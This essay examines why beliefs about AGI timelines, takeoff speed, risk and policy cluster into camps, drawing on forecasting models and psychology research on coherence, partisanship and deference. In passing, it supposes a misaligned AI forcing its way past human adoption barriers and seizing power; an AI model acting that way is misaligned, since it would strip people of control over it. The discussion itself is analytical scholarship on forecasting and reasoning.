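The argument depends on when takeoff starts. If it starts only once AGI exists, its speed can't affect the date of AGI. People who debate this link date the start of takeoff earlier. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) calls takeoff slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. On both measures, a slow takeoff includes years of very useful AI before AGI.

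Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first, and that alone would transform the economy. The LessWrong post *gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* explains why this makes AGI arrive sooner. Useful AI speeds up AI research, attracts money and talent, and replaces workers, some of whom can then work on AI. If takeoff is sudden, AI gives researchers little help until just before AGI, so AGI takes longer to build. In Davidson's model, making takeoff two years shorter delays AGI by three years if AGI is equally hard to build in both cases.

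But nobody knows how hard AGI is to build, and that uncertainty tends to link short timelines with fast takeoff. If AGI is easy, it will come early, and the gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do everything can't be very large. Davidson's central estimate was that training AGI with the algorithms of 2020 would take about 10³⁶ arithmetic operations, and he gave a 25% chance that takeoff would last less than a year. With a central estimate of 10³¹ operations, he would raise that chance to 40%.

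An invented example shows how both claims can be true. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, it arrives in 2030 after a gradual takeoff or 2032 after a sudden one. If it is hard, it arrives in 2045 after a gradual takeoff or 2050 after a sudden one. Gradual takeoff brings AGI sooner in both cases. Suppose also that takeoff is sudden in 80% of the easy cases and gradual in 80% of the hard ones. The average date is about 2036 with a sudden takeoff and 2042 with a gradual one. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

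Two people can agree about every mechanism and still state opposite correlations if one holds the difficulty of building AGI fixed and the other doesn't. Heninger cites Christiano as someone who thinks early AGI and fast takeoff are anti-correlated. Kokotajlo replied that this would be a mistake, because the boost from useful early AI is real but too weak to outweigh the effect of difficulty. He also recalled Christiano saying that takeoff would probably be extremely fast if AGI came by 2030.

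Yudkowsky had made a related complaint in the 2021 discussion, that Christiano treats the date at which superintelligence becomes possible as fixed when he claims that slow takeoff means a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky thinks that date depends on how readily AI's abilities grow, which is what the two sides dispute. On his graph, the slow path begins a little before the fast path peaks and reaches the top later. Someone who expects slow takeoff therefore usually expects the big changes to come later.

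A reader of *gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* showed that its claim can fail even when the difficulty of AGI is held fixed. If a gradual path and a sudden one would reach AGI in the same year without AI's help, the gradual one gets there first, because AI helps it more. If they would instead reach a halfway point in the same year, the gradual one can reach AGI later, because its second half takes longer. Another reader added that early AI brings AGI no closer if research already has all the money and people it can use.

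The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the most detailed model of this link. In 17% of its simulations, once AI does all the research, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes at most about 70% as long as the one before, which was the pace in the model behind *AI 2027*. Among simulations in which AI can replace a company's best programmers by 2027, the share is 35%. One reason is that some assumptions make automation more powerful both before and after that point. Another is that the forecasters assumed AI's coding ability and research judgement would tend to improve together, so part of the correlation comes from that assumption.

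In 2022 Kokotajlo was sure that early AGI and a fast takeoff go together, but he now doubts even the direction of the link. If AGI takes longer, he notes, companies will have accumulated vast amounts of computing power by then, and the first methods to succeed would probably be inefficient, with a lot of room for quick improvement. Late AGI might therefore come with an extremely fast takeoff. Timelines and takeoff speed, the two most discussed beliefs in either package, are linked, but even those who defend the link should be tentative about it.

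The way people use terms can also create correlations between their answers. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, Raemon admits to having long assumed that "slow takeoff" meant AI would take more years to arrive. Respondents who make the same mistake will seem to link slow takeoff with late AGI. Differing definitions of AGI can instead link slow takeoff with early AGI. Ajeya Cotra observes in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that people with the earliest dates often mean a milder kind of AGI, which makes the later climb to superintelligence look longer.

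### What makes two questions orthogonal?

Korzekwa's objection relies on the idea that some questions are orthogonal, meaning that the direct evidence for an answer to one gives no reason for any particular answer to the other. Hedden reaches essentially this definition in *The Rational Partisan* by correcting two earlier ones.

Joshi calls two issues orthogonal if a position on one doesn't commit you to a position on the other. Hedden objects that this counts too many issues as orthogonal. You can support publicly funded health care and oppose publicly funded education without contradicting yourself, but your view of one would naturally influence your view of the other. Similarly, expecting early AGI doesn't commit you to a high p(doom), or vice versa, but the two aren't orthogonal, because your view of one would naturally influence your view of the other.

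The philosopher Michael Huemer called two beliefs logically unrelated if neither, supposing it were true, would be evidence for or against the other. Hedden objects that this definition counts too few pairs of beliefs as unrelated, because when people form camps, any belief can become evidence for another. Suppose the same people predict that computing will keep getting cheaper and that governments will ignore warning shots. If they prove right about computing, you might trust them more about governments. Huemer's definition would then count the two beliefs as related, even though the price of computing has no bearing on how governments respond to warning shots.

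Hedden's solution is to leave out higher-order evidence, such as evidence about who believes what. Two beliefs A and B are orthogonal if

P(A | B) = P(A)

where the probabilities rest only on evidence that bears directly on the two questions. In words, learning that B is true would not change the probability of A. He also offers a version without probabilities, on which two issues are orthogonal if adopting a position on one creates no rational pressure to adopt a particular position on the other. The second version suits policy better, since it is awkward to give a probability to "governments should slow AI down".

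The distinction between direct and higher-order evidence isn't perfectly sharp. A published forecast, for instance, contains facts about AI and is also evidence of what the forecasters believe. Hedden has argued elsewhere that all evidence is higher-order. How far two beliefs support each other also depends on what else you know. In the takeoff debate, early AGI makes fast takeoff more likely if you don't know how hard AGI is to build, and possibly less likely if you do.

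### Ten pairs of beliefs

Of the links between timelines, takeoff and danger, the one from fast takeoff to danger has the best support. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that takeoff speed underlies a huge range of disagreements. If a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons, the first country to build AGI could impose its will on all the others. An AI that could quickly invent a superplague could exterminate us. Slowing down looks much more attractive if it gives people a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before they face that of 2200. She suspects that many people who aren't worried expect AGI soon but think it will change the physical world very slowly.

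Slow takeoff has its own dangers. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* warns of mass unemployment as AI approaches human level at most tasks, and notes that this has often led to unrest. Leogao doubts that people would respond adequately even if takeoff took a few years, and for someone with that view, the exact speed of takeoff changes p(doom) less.

The link between early AGI and danger is more disputable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written that many people at the company consider early AGI with slow takeoff the safest combination. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the reasoning, though its two authors don't fully accept it. In this argument, only a few companies lead the field now, which makes coordination easier. An early start also leaves less of a compute overhang, meaning unused computing power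 that could let AI leap ahead once someone finds the right method. Researchers also learn more from a year of working with powerful AI than from a year of waiting for it. According to the post, late AGI with an equally slow takeoff would be safer still. One reader objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, so companies can't simply choose a slow one.

In the table below, strength means how far someone who comes to accept one belief should move towards the other. Each rating is a judgement about the arguments, not a measurement.

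| Pair of beliefs | Argued link | Direction | Strength | Who disputes it, or what weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI comes early; takeoff is fast | If AGI is easy to build, both are likely | Positive overall, negative if difficulty is fixed | Moderate | Christiano stresses the negative link; Kokotajlo now doubts the overall sign |
| AGI comes early; p(doom) is high | Less time to prepare | Positive | Moderate | Altman thinks an early start allows a slower, safer takeoff |
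| Takeoff is fast; p(doom) is high | Less time to notice and correct faults | Positive | Strong | Leogao expects people to fail in a slower takeoff too |
| Takeoff is fast; governments should slow AI down | Extra time is worth most when events move quickly | Positive | Moderate | A pause could build up a compute overhang |
| Warning shots will change nothing; p(doom) is high | Wasted warnings leave dangers in place | Positive | Moderate | Korzekwa finds no link to the rest of the gloomy model |
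| Warning shots will change nothing; computing keeps getting cheaper | None | None | Orthogonal | A general distrust of attempts to steer technology might connect them |
| Progress will stall; AI firms are a bubble | Investors have paid for abilities that would never arrive | Positive | Moderate to strong | Slow adoption could burst a bubble without any stall |
| Progress will stall; present harms matter most | Fewer future dangers compete for attention | Positive | Weak to moderate | Present harms might matter most even if AGI were near |
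| AI firms are a bubble; present harms matter most | Overvalued firms may rush out bad products | Positive | Close to orthogonal | A company's share price says little about whom its products hurt |
| Adoption is slow; people can keep AI under control | Organisations test AI on minor work before trusting it | Positive | Moderate | Davidson expects misaligned AI to bypass slow adoption |

Each link in the table supports the opposite pair of beliefs equally well. For example, if early AGI is a reason to expect fast takeoff, late AGI is a reason to expect slow takeoff. The table therefore favors neither camp.

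The link between a stall and a bubble is one of the better ones on the sceptical side. If AI stopped improving, companies would struggle to earn what investors expect. If investors lost faith first, companies would have less money for training, and progress would slow. The AI Futures Project, which is in the opposite camp, accepts part of this reasoning. Kokotajlo wrote at the end of 2025 that he would take a fourfold rise in AI revenue during 2026 as evidence for earlier AGI, and a doubling or less as evidence for later AGI. Still, a bubble is poor evidence of a stall. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption and steady technical progress, which could ruin investors who had counted on quick profits.

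The last pair in the table is weaker than it looks, because slow adoption supports confidence about avoiding ordinary accidents much better than confidence about avoiding a takeover. Davidson expects AI that people can control to take about ten years to go from doing 20% of economic tasks to doing more than 95%, even if it gains the ability to do them in about three. But the barriers to adoption work only while people decide where to use AI, and Davidson expects that a misaligned AI capable of taking power would force its way past them. Someone who predicts that adoption will stay slow has therefore already assumed that people stay in charge.

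Two beliefs can both support a conclusion without supporting each other. Expecting AGI soon and expecting warning shots to be useless are both reasons for a high p(doom), but neither is a reason for the other. "AI firms are a bubble" and "present harms matter most" are both reasons to pay less attention to the companies' grand promises, but whether the firms are overvalued has little bearing on which harms matter most. If people reason from separate premises to a conclusion, each premise should correlate with the conclusion, but the premises should correlate little or not at all with each other. If the premises also correlate strongly, something else connects them. People may be starting from the conclusion and accepting whatever supports it, as Heninger suspects, or they may have taken all the premises from the same source.

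### Suspicious convergence

Heninger compares his worry with an older one from *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (Lewis, 2016). In Lewis's example, Oliver has argued that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says that she mainly cares about human welfare, Oliver replies that giving to the opera is best for that too. This would be quite a coincidence, and Eleanor may suspect that Oliver believes it because he loves opera.

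The coincidence is surprising even if the two aims are related. Options that are good for the arts may generally be fairly good for welfare, but the best option for one is seldom the best for the other. Fast runners, for instance, tend to throw further than slow ones, yet the fastest sprinter is rarely the best discus thrower. Lewis does not dispute that an option can be best by one standard and good by another.

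One option is also more likely to be best for several aims when there are few options to choose from. With ten equally promising options, the same one will be best for two unrelated aims 10% of the time, and for three unrelated aims 1% of the time. With only two options, the same one will be best for all three aims 25% of the time. So when people debate only whether to slow AI down or not, one choice will often be best for several aims, and this is little reason for suspicion. Suspicion is more reasonable when someone defends one detailed plan, out of many possible plans, as the best for every aim.

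Altman's position invites the suspicion because his company wants to build AGI soon and has concluded that doing so is also safest. One defender of the argument, commenting on the post that reconstructs it, expected most people to put it down to motivated reasoning. A campaigner who wants to stop AI for fear of extinction, and then finds that stopping it is also the best policy for wages, artists and the climate, deserves the same suspicion. Either could still be right. Lewis stresses that a biased person can have a sound argument, and he admits that he has made suspicious arguments himself for giving to global poverty charities.

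Lewis is concerned with conclusions that stay the same when the reasons for them change, as when Oliver accepts a new aim but keeps his old recommendation. Heninger is concerned with answers that resemble one another at a single moment, even if the person has never changed their mind about anything. Someone could give a mix of gloomy and cheerful answers to the nine questions and still be like Oliver, recommending the same policy however those answers changed. Another person could answer all nine from mood, yet revise every answer, including the policy, as soon as the mood lifted. Asking the questions once might identify the second person, but to identify the first you would have to ask again after the evidence had changed.

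## How could people come to hold a package without reasoning their way to it?

If the evidence does not connect two beliefs, something else has to explain why the same people hold both. Psychologists have found several possible explanations. Some can occur in a single person facing a difficult decision, and others require a group whose members can see what the rest think.

### Arguments that drift towards a verdict

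The verdict people are leaning towards can change how much weight they give the arguments. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, asked college students to decide an invented libel case in which a company sued an investor over a message on an electronic bulletin board. Each side had several arguments, including an analogy for the bulletin board. One side compared it to a newspaper and the other to a telephone system. The students rated the arguments separately before they saw the case, and rated them again after they had reached a verdict. Their ratings had shifted to favour the side they chose.

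Holyoak and Simon also gave different students different information about one point in the dispute. Simon (2004) reports that each version led to more verdicts for the side it favored and shifted the students' judgments on all the other points, even those that had little or nothing to do with the first point. The students were highly confident, although the case was difficult and ambiguous.

Holyoak and Simon explain these results with a network in which the arguments and the verdict influence one another until they settle into a stable pattern. In a toy version, a student scores three arguments at +3, +1 and −2, where positive numbers favor the company. The total is +2, so the student leans towards the company. Each score then moves by half the total. The scores become +4, +2 and −1, and the total rises to +5. After another round they are +6.5, +4.5 and +1.5, so every argument seems to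 favor the company. If new information had cut the first score from +3 to 0 at the start and left the other two unchanged, the same two rounds would have produced −1.75, −0.75 and −3.75, and every argument would seem to favor the investor.

Someone deciding how much to worry about AGI could go through a similar process. A surprising result from an AI company might make early AGI seem more likely and tip them towards worry. They might then come to think that warning shots will be useless and governments incompetent, though the result was not evidence for either. A disappointing result could tip them the other way just as easily.

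The students had nothing to gain from either verdict, so wanting one side to win doesn't explain why their judgments drifted. People usually have to judge from many uncertain, conflicting cues, which is tiring. In *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, Simon and Read suggest that the drift makes the cues fit together, which relieves the conflict and allows people to act. This relief alone can therefore produce motivated coherence, without any social reward. AGI forecasters also face many conflicting cues, but they return to the arguments for years while opponents point out the weak ones. An experiment that students finish in one sitting can't show whether this undoes the drift or entrenches it.

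### One feeling, many judgments

A halo effect occurs when a general liking for something raises people's ratings of its separate qualities. Melissa Finucane and colleagues studied a related pattern in how people judge technologies. Riskier technologies probably tend to be more beneficial, if there is any link, since people rarely tolerate a dangerous technology that does nothing for them. But people tend to judge the opposite, so those who think nuclear power is very useful also tend to think it is safe. In experiments published in 2000, Finucane and colleagues told people about only the benefits or only the risks of a technology. People who learned that its benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of its risks, although they had learned nothing about risks. The inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit also became stronger when people had to answer quickly, which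 suggests that they were relying on an overall feeling.

Liking AI could therefore lead people to believe that it is useful and safe, and disliking it could lead them to believe that it is useless and dangerous. Some enthusiasts and critics do hold these combinations, but the two best-known packages are different. Kokotajlo's camp expects AI to transform the economy and endanger everyone, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect both benefits and harms to arrive gradually. If one feeling lies behind these packages, it is more likely to be about how dramatic the future will be than about whether AI is good or bad.

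The political scientist Robert Jervis used the term "irrational consistency" for people's tendency to judge a policy they favor as better than the alternatives on every count, even when the counts are unrelated. In the debate about banning nuclear tests, for example, supporters of a ban tended to believe that tests endangered health, did little to improve weapons and increased international tension. Opponents of a ban tended to reject all three claims. But the effect of fallout on health has no bearing on what engineers learn from a test, so one would expect many people to think that tests were both harmful and militarily useful, and then to decide which mattered more.

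Some of this consistency has an innocent explanation. Suppose opinions on the three questions are unrelated and evenly split, so that an eighth of the public holds each of the eight possible combinations. If only people whose answers all point the same way feel sure enough to campaign, every campaigner will look irrationally consistent, though nobody has adjusted their beliefs. The three-quarters of the public with mixed views won't campaign. Similarly, the people who write long essays about AGI may be the ones who found that most considerations pointed one way, so their essays are a poor guide to how consistent everyone else is.

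### Taking the party's side

A group can also supply a package ready-made. For *Party Over Policy* (2003), Cohen recruited 48 liberal and 31 conservative students who felt strongly about welfare and showed them a fake newspaper report about a proposed state programme. Some read about a generous plan that paid a family with one child almost $800 a month, plus medical insurance, food stamps and college tuition. Others read about a harsh plan that paid $250 a month and ended after 18 months. Both plans were more extreme than any real programme in the United States. The report said either that 95% of House Democrats and only 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, or the reverse. It also quoted a politician from each party.

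The students rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favor), and their average ratings followed the party much more than the plan:

| Plan | Party in favor | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | Democrats | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Harsh | Democrats | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous | Republicans | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Harsh | Republicans | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberals preferred a harsh plan from Democrats to a generous one from Republicans, and conservatives preferred a generous plan from Republicans to a harsh one from Democrats. Both groups denied that their party had much influence on their views. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the influence of the plan's details at 5.71, their own philosophy of government at 5.88, and the beliefs of typical Democrats or Republicans at 3.25.

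Cohen then checked whether the students had missed what was in the plans. A second group of liberals preferred the generous plan, by 4.75 to 3.31, when they saw no party labels. With labels, they preferred a harsh plan from Democrats to a generous one from Republicans, by 5.00 to 3.20. Students who considered themselves well informed about welfare followed their party just as closely. In a third study, conservatives remembered about ten details of the plans whether or not they saw party labels, so the labels had not stopped them from reading the plans. In a fourth study, the labels changed what people assumed a policy would do and which moral values they saw in it.

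Cohen's samples were small, and he deliberately chose students with strong allegiances. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and McKay, 2026) reports two large experiments on whether knowing more about a policy, or thinking harder about it, makes people rely less on their party. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party*, clear information about the policy reduced the party's influence, but encouraging people to think harder made no measurable difference.

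This gives some reason to expect AI researchers to follow their camp less on questions they know a lot about, such as what current models can do. They know little more than other people about how governments would respond to a warning shot, so on that question they could easily adopt their camp's view instead of forming their own. Being clever or conscientious would not prevent this, and if they resemble Cohen's students, they would not notice themselves doing it.

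### Ten versions of the same history

Cohen's students learned what their party thought, but somebody in the party has to take a position first. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) tested whether chance could decide which party takes which side of an issue. They randomly divided 2,271 Democrats and Republicans among ten separate "worlds" and asked whether they agreed with 20 statements about possible future controversies, chosen because few people had firm opinions on them. In two worlds, people answered without knowing what anyone else thought. In the other eight, they saw which party's members had so far been more likely to agree, and the statement appeared in that party's colour.

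In the two worlds without influence, the parties did not differ significantly on any statement. In the other eight, unrelated opinions formed party packages. In one of these worlds, for example, most Republicans agreed with statements about great books, obedience and gas engines, while most Democrats disagreed. The reverse was true for statements about robot lawyers, licensed jurors and group loyalty.

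But the packages differed between worlds. Thirteen of the 20 statements appealed more to Democrats in some worlds and more to Republicans in others. For any two of the eight worlds, the chance that the parties had swapped sides on a given statement was 49%, about the same as a coin toss. Which opinions went together also varied. In two worlds, people who wanted to ban cryptocurrencies were less likely than others to think life will be better in 100 years, but in a third they were more likely to. On average, the correlations among the statements in one world explained only 3% of the variation in the correlations in another.

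The first few people to answer had much influence on how the parties later divided. The partisan gap among the first ten people correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who came later. Someone who saw only one world could have invented a deep reason why Republicans there liked gas engines and disliked robot lawyers.

Macy and colleagues repeated the experiment as a game with 2,310 people. Before giving their own opinion, participants chose the most plausible explanation of their party's position and then predicted which party would be more likely to agree, with a chance of winning $100. To the researchers' surprise, this weakened the influence of earlier participants. In 38% of cases, people predicted the opposite of what they had just seen, probably because they had been thinking about what each party would naturally want. The parties' leanings in the worlds without influence now predicted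 the outcome better (a correlation of 0.69) than the first ten people did (0.42). The packages still varied between worlds, but less than before.

The design made it easy for accidents to last. The question began "As a Democrat" or "As a Republican", and the participants saw which party was ahead but not by how much. *The marginal majority effect* reanalyses the data and points out that a tiny lead therefore had the same effect as a huge one. Participants might have paid less attention to the lead if they had seen that the parties were almost level. On the other hand, they never spoke to one another, and real groups can put far more pressure on their members.

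Some parts of the packages look more accidental than others, though nobody can rerun the history of the AGI debate to check. The argument that a fast takeoff leaves less time to correct mistakes is strong enough that a few early writers could hardly have turned people against it. Views on open-source AI are more likely to be accidental. People who fear powerful AI mostly want to restrict open models, arguing that nobody can recall a dangerous one after its release. If a few respected early writers had instead stressed that outsiders need open models to find dangerous faults, the same people might now defend open models and think the position obvious.

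### Joining over one issue

The historian Hyrum Lewis (not the Lewis of the opera example) thinks that this kind of conformity explains the packages of American politics. In *The Myth of Left and Right*, he and the political scientist Verlan Lewis argue that no single principle connects what the right believes, or what the left believes. In a reply to the economist Bryan Caplan, who had disputed the book, he gives the example of Mary, who becomes an activist because she sincerely believes that abortion is murder. She meets other opponents of abortion, joins the Republican Party, starts calling herself a conservative and eventually supports tax cuts too. She holds her view of abortion on principle and would never give it up, but she picked up her view of taxes from the people around her. Enough people like Mary would make the two views correlate.

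People in the AGI debate could, like Mary, start with a conviction of their own and take on other beliefs after joining a group that shares it. Someone who worries about AI that hides its goals might take a job at a safety organisation and find a few years later that they also expect AGI by 2030 and oppose open-source AI. Another person, angry about biased facial recognition, might join the industry's critics and gradually come to believe that language models are a dead end.

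Caplan says he agrees with about 85% of this. He objects that some conservative intellectuals refuse to change their views when their party does and insist on their loyalty to "true conservatism", which he thinks should count as evidence for an underlying principle. He suggests that the left's principle is hostility to markets and the right's is hostility to the left.

Lewis replies that the theory doesn't need everyone to conform, only enough people to produce the correlations. He adds that Caplan's proposal contains two issues rather than one and leaves out abortion, drugs and much else. He lists evidence that would change his mind, such as the same package appearing in different cultures, or among people who have never heard of left and right.

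Lewis's reply is reasonable as far as it goes, but conformity could be strong enough to produce the correlations on its own and still be responsible for only half of them. This matters more for AI than for American politics, because some beliefs about AGI support one another, while views on abortion and tax rates have little to do with each other. A package of beliefs is therefore weaker evidence of conformity among AI forecasters than among voters.

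The pattern of correlations also can't show whether people reasoned their way to a package. In the earlier example of people who accept or reject a belief M, we could replace "accepts M" with "belongs to the camp", and every number in the table would stay the same. A camp whose members each adopt 80% of its positions out of loyalty would show the same correlations as a group of people who each reason imperfectly from M.

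### Does any of this require a motive?

Cohen's results can be explained without assuming that loyalty overrode judgment. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, examine two standard designs. In the first, people read that either their own party or the other party supports a policy. In the second, they read about a study whose methods stay the same while its conclusion either suits their politics or doesn't. Researchers often attribute any difference in the answers to motive, but both designs also change what people have reason to believe.

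Suppose a liberal thinks that Democrats support 80% of good welfare plans and 30% of bad ones. If she would otherwise give a plan a 50% chance of being good, learning that Democrats support it should raise that chance to 73% (0.4 / 0.55). A conservative who trusts Republicans in the same way should move in the opposite direction, and neither would be doing so to defend a team. Similarly, a person who already has good evidence against a conclusion should suspect a study that reaches it, as a physicist would suspect a report of a perpetual motion machine.

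The students' denial that their party influenced them also leaves open whether they followed it out of trust or loyalty. It shows that they had little insight into their own reasoning, but people can be unaware of either motive. Macy's participants, too, may have followed their party because they assumed that people who share their values would judge a new issue as they would.

In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst goes further and argues that rational people can drift apart even when they can foresee the drift. He recalls how G. A. Cohen, later a well-known philosopher, had to choose between Oxford and Harvard in 1961. Most students at Oxford accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, and most at Harvard rejected it. Cohen had no view, but he could predict which one he would hold after choosing. A graduate today choosing between an AI safety organisation and a department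 that studies technology and society is in much the same position.

On the usual theory of rational belief, something must have gone wrong. If you expect good evidence to leave you more confident of a claim, you should already be more confident now. So your confidence today should equal the average of the levels you might rationally reach later:

P(A) = the expected value of your later P(A)

Dorst thinks the rule can fail when evidence is ambiguous. In his example, you see a string of letters and blanks and have to judge whether some English word fits it, as "planet" fits P_AN_T. If you find a word, you know the answer, but if you don't, you can't tell whether there is no word or you missed it.

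Suppose half the puzzles in a large set have solutions, and you find half of those solutions. You become certain that the 25% of puzzles you solved have solutions. Only a third of the remaining puzzles have one, so if you knew how good you were at finding solutions, your confidence in each should fall to 33%. Your average confidence across all the puzzles would then stay at 50% (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.33). But Dorst argues that if you aren't sure what your failure to find a solution means, it can be rational to stay close to 50% on each unsolved puzzle. If you fall only to 47%, your average rises to 60%. You now believe that clearly more than half the puzzles have solutions, even though you could expect each search to make you more accurate and could have predicted the overall result.

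According to Dorst, people's existing beliefs make it easier for them to spot flaws in arguments against their view than in arguments for it. A forecaster who expects AGI soon might find a real mistake in a sceptical paper and rightly discount it, and a sceptic might do the same with a forecasting model. If both continue for years, each will have a long list of the other side's real mistakes and feel more certain than at the start. Neither has been lazy or dishonest, but at least one is moving away from the truth, so Dorst's account defends the people in a camp without supporting its conclusions.

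Some experimenters have controlled for prior beliefs. They ask participants to estimate, for example, how crime changed under a certain president, choosing a figure that is as likely to be too high as too low. Each participant then receives a message that the true figure is either higher or lower, and judges whether the message is reliable. By the participant's own estimate, the two messages are equally likely to be true, so neither deserves more trust, but people still tend to trust the one that suits their party. This is better evidence of motive than Cohen's study, though it doesn't show how much of a party's package depends on motive.

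Defenders of the motivational account add that trust and honest search may explain why partisans differ, but not why their mistakes so often flatter their own side. They compare partisans to good press secretaries, who rarely invent facts, since obvious lies persuade nobody, but select and present facts to justify their party's claim to power. Partisans do something similar without realising it. During the Iraq war, Democrats and Republicans came to agree about how many Americans had died but disagreed about whether the number was high or low. People randomly assigned to argue for a conclusion also start to believe it.

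Like press secretaries, people can favour beliefs that help their side even when those beliefs are unpleasant. Partisans, for example, exaggerate crime and other threats when their party promises to deal with them. A frightening forecast may likewise distress a campaigner and still help the campaign, so the common defence that nobody would want to believe in a high p(doom) doesn't clear pessimists about AI of motivated reasoning. Evidence that progress is slowing is similarly useful to a critic who has spent years mocking predictions of AGI.

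It is hard to judge how far this comparison applies to AI. The camps compete for money, talent and influence over governments, as parties do. But voters can be wrong about the economy for decades without suffering for it, while people who publish dates for AGI milestones can expect opponents to quote the dates they get wrong. Motive is therefore likely to matter less in forecasts about next year's models than in claims about whether a misaligned AI would seize power, which no one can check before it is too late.

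### Motives on every side

Accusations of bias in the timeline debate usually concern money or status. Companies can gain more of both by promising AGI soon. Nonprofits and universities that study AGI's dangers also benefit, because their advice is more valuable when a technology has huge promise and huge risks. Sceptics also point to the appeal of living at the most important moment in history, and to communities where people can lose friends for doubting that AGI will arrive.

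Those who expect AGI soon reply that long timelines have their own attractions. Older researchers remember the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after the field had promised too much, and a cautious date protects their credibility. A cautious date also sounds more scientific, and it spares people from rethinking their careers or worrying about their children.

Almost everybody has a possible motive for their beliefs about AGI timelines, whether they expect AGI soon or much later. The motives in the table below are plausible but unproven.

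| Group | Motive to expect AGI soon | Motive to expect AGI late |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Attracts investors and staff | Weakens the case for strict regulation |
| AI safety organisations | Makes their work look urgent to donors | Gives their research time to succeed |
| University researchers | Makes governments seek their advice | Protects the field if the hype collapses |
| Critics of the industry | Makes the companies look more dangerous | Lets them expose exaggeration |
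| The general public | Gives ordinary life a sense of historic importance | Allows people to keep their plans |

An accusation of bias is useful only if it predicts something, such as that a person's forecasts will change when their job does, because a motive can be found after the fact for almost any opinion. Motives can also reverse over time. Predicting that AGI would come soon invited ridicule when most researchers thought it was distant, but in an AI company where everyone expects it within five years, it is awkward to say it will take thirty.

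A proven motive affects how much weight an assertion deserves, but it does not show that the belief is false. Suppose the head of an AI company has a 90% chance of announcing that AGI is near if it is near, and a 60% chance if it is not. The announcement then turns even odds into odds of 3 to 2 in favor of AGI being near. If the announcement is equally likely in both cases, the odds stay even. It would be evidence against early AGI only if companies were more likely to promise AGI when it was far off, and a wish to raise money is not by itself a reason to expect that.

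Motive is a weaker reason to discount an argument than an announcement, because other people can check the argument's steps. Even if a forecaster chose a growth rate because they wanted to be right, critics can change the number and see whether the forecast still holds. Motive is still a good reason to check carefully, especially where the author had to choose between defensible assumptions or decide which evidence to leave out.

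AI companies had strong incentives to exaggerate in 2019, and many people discounted their claims for that reason. But AI became far more capable and useful over the following years than many of those sceptics expected.

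## Could the packages come from trusting the same people?

Most people who discounted the companies' claims could not check them, so they had to decide whom to trust. Nearly everyone with a view about AGI has to do this on at least some questions. Deference can produce a package without independent reasoning, because people can adopt someone else's answers without working out how they connect. They don't need motivated coherence either, because they may only want to be right. If a thousand people trust the same person on everything, they will all hold the same package, and the only reasoning or bias behind it may be that person's.

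### Why trusting others can be reasonable

A good forecast of AGI draws on chip manufacturing, machine learning, economics and politics, and nobody is an expert in all of them. Woodard's *What's Wrong With Partisan Deference?* sets out the usual argument for deference in politics as a process of elimination. People can think for themselves, suspend judgment or defer. They don't have time to investigate every issue, and novices who try often become overconfident after a little research. People who suspend judgment on everything leave the decisions to others anyway, so they ought to defer. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* accepts something similar for newcomers to AI, that if someone they respect has studied the subject for years and thinks catastrophe is very likely, they should probably take that into account.

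Trust can also reasonably spread from one topic to another. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a forecaster is skilled and gets 90% of questions right, and a 50% chance that she does no better than a coin toss. She has a 70% chance of being right about the next question. If she gets three questions in a row right, the chance that she is skilled rises to 85%, and her chance of being right about the fourth rises to 84%. You can therefore have good reason to believe her about something you know nothing about. But this assumes that all four questions call for the same skill. Three good forecasts of AI test scores justify trusting her fourth, but they are much weaker evidence that she is right about how Congress would respond to an AI disaster.

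In *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information on the Beliefs* (2024), Maarten van Doorn of Radboud University argues that people who trust their own political side are often trying to be accurate. We judge a source by whether it is competent and whether it means us well, and he thinks shared values are a sign of both. Which health policy is best depends partly on your values, so an expert who shares them is more likely to recommend a policy you would want. An expert with different values may have a reason to mislead you, especially on a heated topic. On this account, people could sensibly rely more on their own side as a debate becomes more polarised.

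Van Doorn concedes that the point about good intentions is the weaker one. People on your own side can exploit your trust, and a public figure who lies to opponents usually has to lie to supporters in the same speech. He has better evidence that partisans are not blindly loyal. In one experiment, Trump and Biden voters read persuasive messages about a policy and moved towards them about as much even when they learned that their own leader disagreed. In another, partisans moved towards positions taken by the other party's leader. Cohen's students followed their party much more closely, so people evidently vary in how much they defer. But loyalty alone can't explain the newer results.

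### Why it often goes wrong

Woodard agrees that people who came to the same values separately could sensibly defer to one another, but she doubts that many partisans did. Research in the United States suggests that people usually acquire a party early in life, from family and friends, and that the party then shapes their values. When people's party and their position on an issue no longer matched, 53% of the changes brought the position into line with the party, and only 28% brought the party into line with the position. If your values came from your party, sharing them with its members is a poor reason to trust those members, because you would have found the other party just as trustworthy if you had grown up in it.

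Van Doorn replies that voters who change their position may be learning from politicians who know more. He adds that parties are built around groups, such as rural or working-class people, whose members know things from experience that outsiders don't. This is a better defence of changing your mind about policies than of changing your values. A politician may well know more than you about hospital funding, but is less obviously a better judge of how much you should care about equality.

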